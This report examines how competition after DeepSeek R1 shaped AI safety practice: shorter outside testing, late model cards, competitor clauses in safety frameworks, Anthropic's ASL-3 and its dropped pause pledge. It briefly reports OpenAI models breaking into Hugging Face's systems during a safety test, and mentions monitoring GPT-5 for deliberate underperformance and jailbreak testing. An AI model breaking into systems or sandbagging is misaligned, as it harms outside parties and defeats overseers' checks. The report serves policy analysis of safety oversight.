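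Whether Google broke its Seoul commitment depends on how the text is read, since it sets no deadline in days and Google did eventually publish a card. But a promise to be open about risks is mainly useful if people can read the information before or while a model spreads. Google's interpretation lets millions of people use a model before any report is due, which defeats most of that purpose. The British institute's late access seems worse than the late card, because a government tester who finds a problem after launch cannot prevent misuse in the first weeks. OpenAI's schedule also drew complaints, but it gave both government institutes access to o3 before launch.

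Google had already released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a model card in December 2024, before R1 came out. The Google model that shared first place with R1 on Chatbot Arena in January was also labeled experimental. But Google made 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025, when a card was due by Doshi's own rule, and the model still had none at the beginning of April. This lapse came after R1, and it is harder to defend than the one that prompted the letter.

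Doshi's remarks tie the faster launches to competition in general, and Google had several competitors to worry about, including OpenAI, which it had been trying to catch up with since ChatGPT launched in 2022. DeepSeek may have added to the urgency in early 2025, but no public statement from Google connects the late cards to it. Google also had far less to lose from R1 than OpenAI. If R1 had been the main cause of worse reporting, OpenAI's reporting should have worsened more than Google's, yet OpenAI published cards for o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and o3 on launch day while Google published nothing for weeks.

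### Testing and reporting since 2025

Outside testing at OpenAI became more thorough for a while after the spring of 2025. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July, four weeks before the launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls this evaluation "a big step forward". METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading. OpenAI has since written that it lets some outside groups read a model's chain of thought directly and test versions with fewer safeguards. This kind of access may be more useful for finding hidden dangers than an extra week with the finished product.

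The improvement may be due to a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which the European Union published in July 2025. Its guidance, quoted by miclchen, is that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. GPT-5 launched on 7 August, exactly 20 business days after 10 July, though METR's own work took three weeks.

The longer periods did not become normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access more than a few weeks before launch as rare across the industry. The British institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to miclchen's list. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers again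 said they had days where they used to have weeks. Many also had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on use, so they could not finish large tests in the time they had.

These complaints, made when R1 was eighteen months old, are almost the same as those of April 2025. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios an explanation that does not depend on any particular rival. He said companies give testers access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". A tester who objects too strongly to a short deadline may not be invited next time.

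The record on safety reports is more mixed. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 but did publish them for its later main models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google still tends not to name its outside testers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the British lawmakers had asked it to. It is unclear whether either company now publishes a full report on the day of every major release.

Even safety reports published on time may be losing some of their value. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a public launch is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and badly behaved model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a system card published on launch day would have come too late to prevent it.

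## Framework clauses that allow weaker safeguards if a rival has them

On 15 April 2025, the day before it launched o3, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it reduce its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Outsiders can only guess how much competition contributed to short tests and late model cards, but in this clause OpenAI named a competitor's conduct as a possible reason to lower its safeguards. The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered them, and Anthropic had published a similar clause three months before R1.

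### What the clause allows

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies the clause only when a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. It defines these levels for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

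Even then, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in that area only if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has such a system and lacks such safeguards.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

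These are real restrictions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The Safety Advisory Group recommends a course of action, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, if necessary without waiting for the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk.

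Rivals' weak safeguards can also influence OpenAI's ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for a High model, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' protections. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this review. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because other deployments already pose a risk, and OpenAI would not have to call the decision an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them. This passage drew much less attention than the adjustment clause, but it may well matter more in practice.

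### The other changes of April 2025

The loudest complaints were about persuasion, which OpenAI no longer rates in the new version. It now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules and by looking for abuse after release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

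The researcher has a point about testing, since no laboratory test can reproduce an election. Propaganda also seldom causes the sudden mass harm that the new framework is meant to prevent. But the old rating could have blocked a release, because OpenAI could not launch a model still rated high after safeguards, whereas usage rules only let the company punish abuse after it has begun.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models given extra training. He had just criticised the company's testing of customised models in the Financial Times. He was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." According to a footnote in the framework, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional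 safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. But testing is the usual way to find such a reason, and a few weeks of training on specialist biology data might make a model more dangerous without anyone expecting it.

OpenAI kept some provisions on fine-tuning. A model can come back under the framework if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or releases its weights. The framework also recommends fine-tuning to estimate what attackers could do with released weights, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss that summer.

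It is less clear that OpenAI loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones with precautions. But the old limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if it had contained them well enough. OpenAI used to check this by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, which it now calls a flawed approach. It replaced those tests with a separate report on how well each safeguard works, which is an improvement if the reports are thorough.

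Specialists who read the whole document disagreed about it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks and that its list of changes was incomplete. Another early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. It mainly criticized OpenAI for hardly saying how certain it must be that a safeguard works, which is why it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

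None of these changes is visibly connected to DeepSeek. OpenAI was also not alone in treating persuasion as a lesser risk. Goldman and Kahn note that the European Union's draft code of practice was moving disinformation tests from mandatory to voluntary that spring.

### Anthropic's earlier clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024 contains the same idea in a footnote. If another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasons that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

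Google's version is vaguer. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, Google argues that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer of comparable models adopts them. Its own use of the framework therefore "may depend on" whether others have similar rules. Google may also lower the recommended protection against theft of a model's weights if other widely available models can do much the same and have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.

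| Policy | What a rival must do first | What the company may relax | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar rules | Its use of its own framework | None in that passage |
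| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Its safeguards in that area | Confirm, announce, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three as written. Anthropic could have weakened its safeguards before a rival had built anything dangerous, and its footnote did not require it to remain safer than that rival. Google might be able to weaken its safeguards without a dangerous rival, simply because other companies had not adopted comparable rules. Critics focused on OpenAI, perhaps because it is the best-known company and stated the idea prominently rather than in a footnote.

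Meta's framework of 3 February 2025 has a similar effect, though less directly. It puts a model in the most serious category only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed attacks (Meta, 2025). The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools. If a Chinese company published a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and Meta then built an equally capable one, Meta's model would, on a natural reading, enable nothing unique. It might therefore escape the top category without Meta relaxing any rule. OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by comparing the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't change the baseline. In a later version of Meta's policy, the test is instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, which a second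 dangerous model could still do.

The idea of a competitor clause therefore predates R1, and OpenAI did not need DeepSeek to think of it. OpenAI knew its competitors' policies well. It credits Anthropic with inspiring its new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

### The deadline set in Seoul

The Seoul commitments explain the timing of Google's and Meta's frameworks better than R1 does, although both frameworks were published only two weeks after R1 came out. The commitments set a deadline for frameworks, though not for reports on individual models. Companies that signed in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta refers to that promise in the opening lines of its policy, and Google's announcement came a week before the summit, as Semafor's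 *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. By March, twelve developers had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The deadline explains when the frameworks were published, but not all of their wording. Google was already revising its May 2024 framework and could have changed a paragraph in the two weeks after R1's release, though no public evidence suggests that DeepSeek prompted it to do so.

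OpenAI's revision came two months after Paris, so the summit does not explain its timing. The first version dated from December 2023, and OpenAI had labelled it a beta, so an update was due in any case. OpenAI's reasons for the revision included "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". DeepSeek was surely one of the companies its staff had in mind, but the phrase fits xAI or Meta equally well, so the link to R1 is only plausible.

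### Applying the conditions to R1

R1 certainly lacked comparable safeguards, which is relevant to whether R1 would have allowed OpenAI to use its clause. Arrieta and colleagues, who had tested o3-mini before its launch, put 1,260 provocative or harmful prompts to o3-mini and a version of R1. They judged about 12% of R1's answers unsafe (roughly 151), compared with 1.2% of o3-mini's (roughly 15).

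The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek. The team used a version with 70 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the full model, and the full R1 might have done better or worse. If the filter that blocked many prompts in their larger test of o3-mini was also running here, part of the difference comes from OpenAI's service rather than o3-mini's training. The filter still matters to someone choosing between the two, because a person who downloads R1 doesn't get one.

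Other evaluations reached similar conclusions. DeepSeek itself rated the bare R1 model's safety "moderate", about level with an early version of GPT-4o. Later in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models, including the May update of R1, and found them much easier to jailbreak than American ones. Users can also remove R1's refusals, as they can with any open-weight model.

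But weak refusals do not make a model high-risk in the sense of the clause, because the High level depends on what a model can do rather than on whether it refuses. OpenAI tests for that level with versions of its own models that refuse almost nothing, so that refusals do not hide dangerous capabilities. A model that readily gives a would-be poisoner useless instructions has very weak safeguards but little dangerous capability. Many unsafe answers in a broad test like Arrieta's are also far less serious than help with a biological weapon.

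R1 did not meet the clause's capability condition. OpenAI wrote in the revised framework that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. R1 was roughly level with o1, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. The later biology tests for gpt-oss support this conclusion. OpenAI placed even the retrained gpt-oss below its High capability threshold, and that model generally beat the May update of R1. Retraining R1 the same way would probably have narrowed the gap, but R1 would have needed to perform much better than gpt-oss to change the conclusion.

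So when OpenAI published the clause, it could not have applied to R1. If DeepSeek influenced the wording at all, OpenAI was preparing for a successor to R1.

If R1 had reached the High level in biology, OpenAI could have confirmed it fairly easily by downloading the weights, removing the refusals and running its own tests. With a closed rival, it would have had to rely on published reports and whatever its staff could extract through the rival's service. A paragraph in a system card would have been enough for a public announcement.

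The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easier to meet when the rival's safeguards are weak, so it would hardly have restrained OpenAI. Using the 1,260 prompts as a rough measure, OpenAI could have let the number of unsafe answers rise from 15 to 75 and still had half as many as the R1 version. Almost any safeguard is also more protective than releasing open weights that nobody monitors.

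That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main limit on using the clause. An attacker who could already use R1 would gain little from looser filters at OpenAI unless OpenAI's model were better at biology. Two models can also both fall in the High category even though one is much more useful to a terrorist. A company should therefore find this condition hard to satisfy honestly while it has a lead, and easier once it has fallen behind its least careful rival. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI still had a lead.

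### Is such a clause a good idea?

A filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks some vaccine researchers. If a free model answers the same questions for everyone, attackers can switch to it, and a company that keeps its filter may lose users and revenue for very little added safety.

Another argument for the clause is that OpenAI could weaken its policy without one. It calls the framework a living document and can rewrite it at any time, as it did with persuasion. Under the clause, it has at least promised to announce the change, give reasons and keep its safeguards above a minimum. If a company is going to respond to its rivals anyway, it is better to set the procedure in advance than to improvise a justification later.

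Critics were not persuaded. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it promised about safety was "carved in stone". The article quotes the short version of the clause from OpenAI's post and leaves out the four conditions, so readers could think OpenAI had set no limits on using it. But Marcus's objection also applies to the longer version, because a promise that depends on other companies' behaviour is worth less to the public. It also gives those companies less reason to improve.

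In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader reduces its precautions when a follower gets closer, however careful the follower is. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards only if the rival is also dangerous and poorly protected. R1 narrowed the gap in early 2025 without coming near the danger threshold, so a company that kept to the clause would have left its safeguards unchanged. In that respect, the clause guards against the erosion the model predicts.

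The weakest part of the argument for these clauses is the claim that one more unprotected model adds little risk. If a hundred people would misuse a model when it was easy, and ninety of them moved to a rival's model after OpenAI's refused, the safeguard would still have stopped ten, who might be lazy, badly informed or unable to run the other model. Calling the added risk "little" is a judgement about those ten, made by a company that would profit from looser rules. Outsiders could not easily check that judgement. OpenAI would not show even METR its thresholds for calling a model High, and the same secrecy would make it hard to verify what OpenAI had confirmed about a competitor.

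The clause seems defensible as a written rule but risky when OpenAI applies it to itself. OpenAI could have removed much of the objection by requiring an outside body to confirm the rival's capability and the effect on overall risk, but it did not.

### Has any company used one?

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by the beginning of December 2026. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the company could hardly have used it in secret without breaking it. Google's wording has no such requirement, and OpenAI's advisers may also take rivals' models into account in an ordinary review without a public acknowledgement. Anthropic had rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) so that more of it depends on competitors, but in July 2026 the policy still stated that a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones press ahead "has not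 yet arisen".

The release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI defended partly by pointing to Chinese models, came closest to a use of the clause. But OpenAI did not need the clause, because gpt-oss was below the High level.

In 2026 OpenAI tightened its requirements instead. That August it said that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The clause allowing weaker safeguards may therefore not survive in its original form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, which the company admits slow down releases. The Hugging Face break-in that July had given OpenAI a pressing reason to add these reviews, so it was hardly choosing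 freely to be more careful than its rivals.

On 1 December InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted shared standards for the whole industry, so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That uncertainty would also make the clause hard to invoke, because a company that does not know how its rivals protect their models cannot rigorously confirm that their safeguards are weaker.

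## Anthropic's response

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed much less than OpenAI did after R1. It kept its prices, reserved its first reasoning mode for paying customers and, four months after R1's release, launched a new model with stricter safeguards. Its most visible reaction came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used R1 to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason.

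### R1's cost as part of a trend

Amodei published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in the last week of January 2025. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and R1 seemed to show that Chinese companies could manage without them. Amodei answered that R1's cost was not unusual.

He starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says was trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He adds another factor of two because DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was somewhat worse than Sonnet. He therefore calls a cost about eight times lower "totally normal". If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 would be expected to cost $5 million, slightly less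 than the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported.

The answer depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, starting from the same $40 million, V3 would have been expected to cost about $12 million, and DeepSeek would have trained it for half that. The older figure is probably too low, because it leaves out improvements in hardware and efficiency, but nobody outside these companies can say where the true rate lies between the two. Amodei was also judging a competitor's product, although he praised V3's engineering as genuinely innovative.

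R1 itself impressed him less. Training models to reason was so new that companies were spending very little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore match o1 for the time being. He expected this parity to end once they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why Amodei wanted tighter chip controls

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected that AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, he thought it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead; otherwise, he expected the United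 States and its allies to be ahead, perhaps for a long time.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei argued that export controls could never have stopped a purchase of that size, but that $100 billion worth of chips would be hard to hide. He wanted the government to go further and ban sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell there.

The essay contains no argument about AI safety, but Amodei made one on 5 February in an interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) for the podcast *ChinaTalk*. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this reasoning, since in the model holding the follower back lets the leader be more cautious.

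However, a lead over China would not protect Anthropic from American rivals such as OpenAI, which would take some of its customers if it alone spent six months on safety. Amodei answered that one law could bind all the American companies. Yet he told Schneider that the usual objection to such laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". He hoped export controls would create a large enough lead for the US to regulate without being overtaken. His plan therefore requires Washington both to tighten the controls and to pass a law. If it only tightened the controls, companies could use the extra time to build faster.

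He also criticized DeepSeek's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would provide hard-to-find information about biological weapons, DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not consider the model dangerous yet, but advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously before its models improved.

### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

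Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power, while American companies lost sales.

Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors. That conclusion seems hasty. He told Schneider that there were ways to train a model despite the H800's slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the rules. Having to work around that limit is the kind of pressure Brookings described.

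But R1 is a poor test of strict controls. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought the chips it used for V3 before the ban. This shows the first version of the rules was too loose. It was still unclear whether a Chinese company could keep up without any such chips.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* raised a different problem, that China could steal the first very powerful models even if it had few chips. The commenter admitted that China might still lack the computing power to run many copies. Amodei told Schneider that keeping model weights from a determined state for two years would be "quite challenging", so his plan relied on American companies achieving much better security than they had.

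### The case for cooperation

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, question the goal of winning the AI race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. They argue that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, should run, but that two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

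Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −3, and calling off the race is worth 0. Racing then has an expected value of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. On these numbers, a country with a large lead should race and a country with even odds should not, so a closer rival is a reason to stop. Goldstein and Salib accept that in a real AI race each step ahead may be worth more than the last, which favours effort by a country that is well ahead. They argue that extra effort gains the least near a tie, because the other side can match it.

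One proposal is for a joint US-Chinese laboratory, with checks modelled on nuclear arms treaties. Building the most powerful systems probably takes large industrial sites, which would be hard to hide. Amodei was sceptical because, as he understood it, China had shown little interest in earlier American overtures on AI safety. He thought only compelling evidence of danger would make either government stop.

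Amodei disagrees with Goldstein and Salib mainly about whether the United States could stay ahead for long. If it could, Amodei's plan might buy time for safety, but otherwise years of chip controls would have made it harder to build the trust needed for a joint laboratory. Neither side relied on R1 having caught up with American models. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI had already announced o3, which was well ahead of R1.

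### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. It cost the same as its predecessor, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). The output price was almost seven times R1's. Free users got the model without its reasoning mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had already started offering reasoning to free users.

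R1 could have influenced one feature of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full display of its reasoning. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that R1 also showed its reasoning in full, while o1 did not. In his essay a few weeks before the model's release, Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, but no public statement shows that Anthropic copied the feature. Anthropic had very probably started work on the model before R1 came out, because Amodei wrote in January that the company had already seen large gains from this kind of training.

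### What ASL-3 required

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, each ASL is a set of safeguards required once a model reaches a certain level of danger. Earlier Claude models had ASL-2, which included defences against opportunistic thieves and training to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 has to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states.

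Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes two groups of measures, the first of which limits misuse. Separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably extract long sequences of weapon-making instructions. Getting the chemical formula for sarin out of Claude does not count as defeating ASL-3, because the formula is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks and watches for people using new ones.

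The second group includes more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. For example, two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes per second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

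Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections, and called the decision to apply them a precaution. The decision was less voluntary than that suggests, because Anthropic's policy also required ASL-3 for any model it could not show to be well below the danger threshold. Still, Anthropic judged its own test results, and a company looking for an excuse could have read ambiguous results as showing that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic had honestly reached that conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier.

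### How far this counts against erosion

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in the spring of 2025, accepting a moderate increase in computing costs and the risk of blocking some legitimate questions. This is evidence against the idea that R1 made American developers less careful in general. R1 did not cause this improvement in safety. The company had written ASL-3 into its policy before R1 came out, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it prepared the measures in advance because it expected its next models to need them.

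Anthropic was under less pressure from R1 than OpenAI was. It concentrated on business customers and hoped to overtake OpenAI in sales to software developers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*. A free chatbot threatened that business less than it threatened ChatGPT. Amodei also maintained that Claude was much better than DeepSeek's models at coding, which many of these customers were paying for. Banks and software companies hardly notice a filter that blocks instructions for nerve agents, so Anthropic lost few sales because of ASL-3.

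The security controls are weaker evidence of restraint than the classifiers, because they also protect the model weights, Anthropic's most valuable property. Amodei told Schneider that the company designed its security levels largely with competition between the United States and China in mind. The risk that a rival might steal the weights gives Anthropic more reason to adopt such controls, so competition with China probably strengthened them.

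Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the announcement, according to the company's list of versions. On the day of the launch, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises. Anthropic admitted that it still had work to do to protect against sophisticated insiders. The new safeguards were nonetheless stricter than those on any earlier Claude model.

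### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The old policy had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that the new version drops this promise and turns some of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these recommendations is security good enough to stop theft by states. Amodei's plan for a two-year lead had depended on that level of security.

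Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations. These apply to "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
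| Some close competitors cannot | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and describes the situation that people worried about racing fear most. The policy now resembles the race model in calling for more caution when the lead is wide. Unlike the model, it sets a minimum, because Anthropic promises to keep ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also promises a public risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

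Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons in its announcement: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The policy itself adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider "heightened competition" had played a part.

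Anthropic's announcement did not blame any particular developer, Chinese or American, and mentioned OpenAI and Google DeepMind only to credit them with adopting similar policies. The developers with the weakest protections could include DeepSeek, but the argument applies equally to xAI or Meta. R1 was also thirteen months old by then. It may have contributed if it helped turn Washington against regulation, but much less directly than if Anthropic had been reacting to the model itself.

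Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. He considers the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the same reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

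Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that the competitor clause in the 2024 policy had already made the pledge conditional. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive requirements or a pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports.

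The competitor clause is a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic could invoke it only when a rival was at or near a danger threshold, whereas Version 3.0 gives up the general pledge in advance. This is competitive safety erosion in Anthropic's promises for the future, but not in the protections it already had in place. No public evidence links the change to R1.

### The distillation accusation

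The day before it published the new policy, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers, and produce inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other data, but published only a summary of its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

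Anthropic acknowledges that companies routinely distill their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and industry practice begins. Using fake accounts is hard to defend wherever that line is drawn.

Anthropic used the accusation to argue again for export controls. It claimed that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that large-scale copying needed advanced chips. A year earlier, Amodei had accepted DeepSeek's account of its training and credited its success to talented engineers. Both explanations can be partly true, especially as they concern different models. But Anthropic concluded from both DeepSeek's skill in 2025 and its alleged copying in 2026 that export controls were needed, so neither event seems to have tested its policy much.

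The figures for DeepSeek also do little to support the claim about rapid progress. If each exchange had produced 2,000 tokens, all 150,000 would have cost about $4,500 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output price. A small set of good reasoning examples can be valuable in training, but Anthropic did not show how much these exchanges improved any DeepSeek model.

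## Government reactions in early 2025

Amodei wanted Washington to respond to R1 with tighter limits on chip sales. Within four weeks of the model's release, governments made several other decisions about AI, most of which favoured lighter rules. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the United States and Britain declined to sign an international declaration in Paris, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on compensation for harm from AI, and Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute. Trump had promised to revoke the order long before R1, and older causes explain the other decisions at least as well as Chinese progress does. R1 had a much more direct effect on DeepSeek's own products, which several governments restricted.

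### The end of Biden's AI order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required developers to share safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. According to Defense One (2024), the order had also led to guidance on how federal agencies could use AI in high-risk settings.

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that Trump was soon telling campaign audiences he would revoke it. In July 2024, six months before R1's release, the Republican Party put the promise in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

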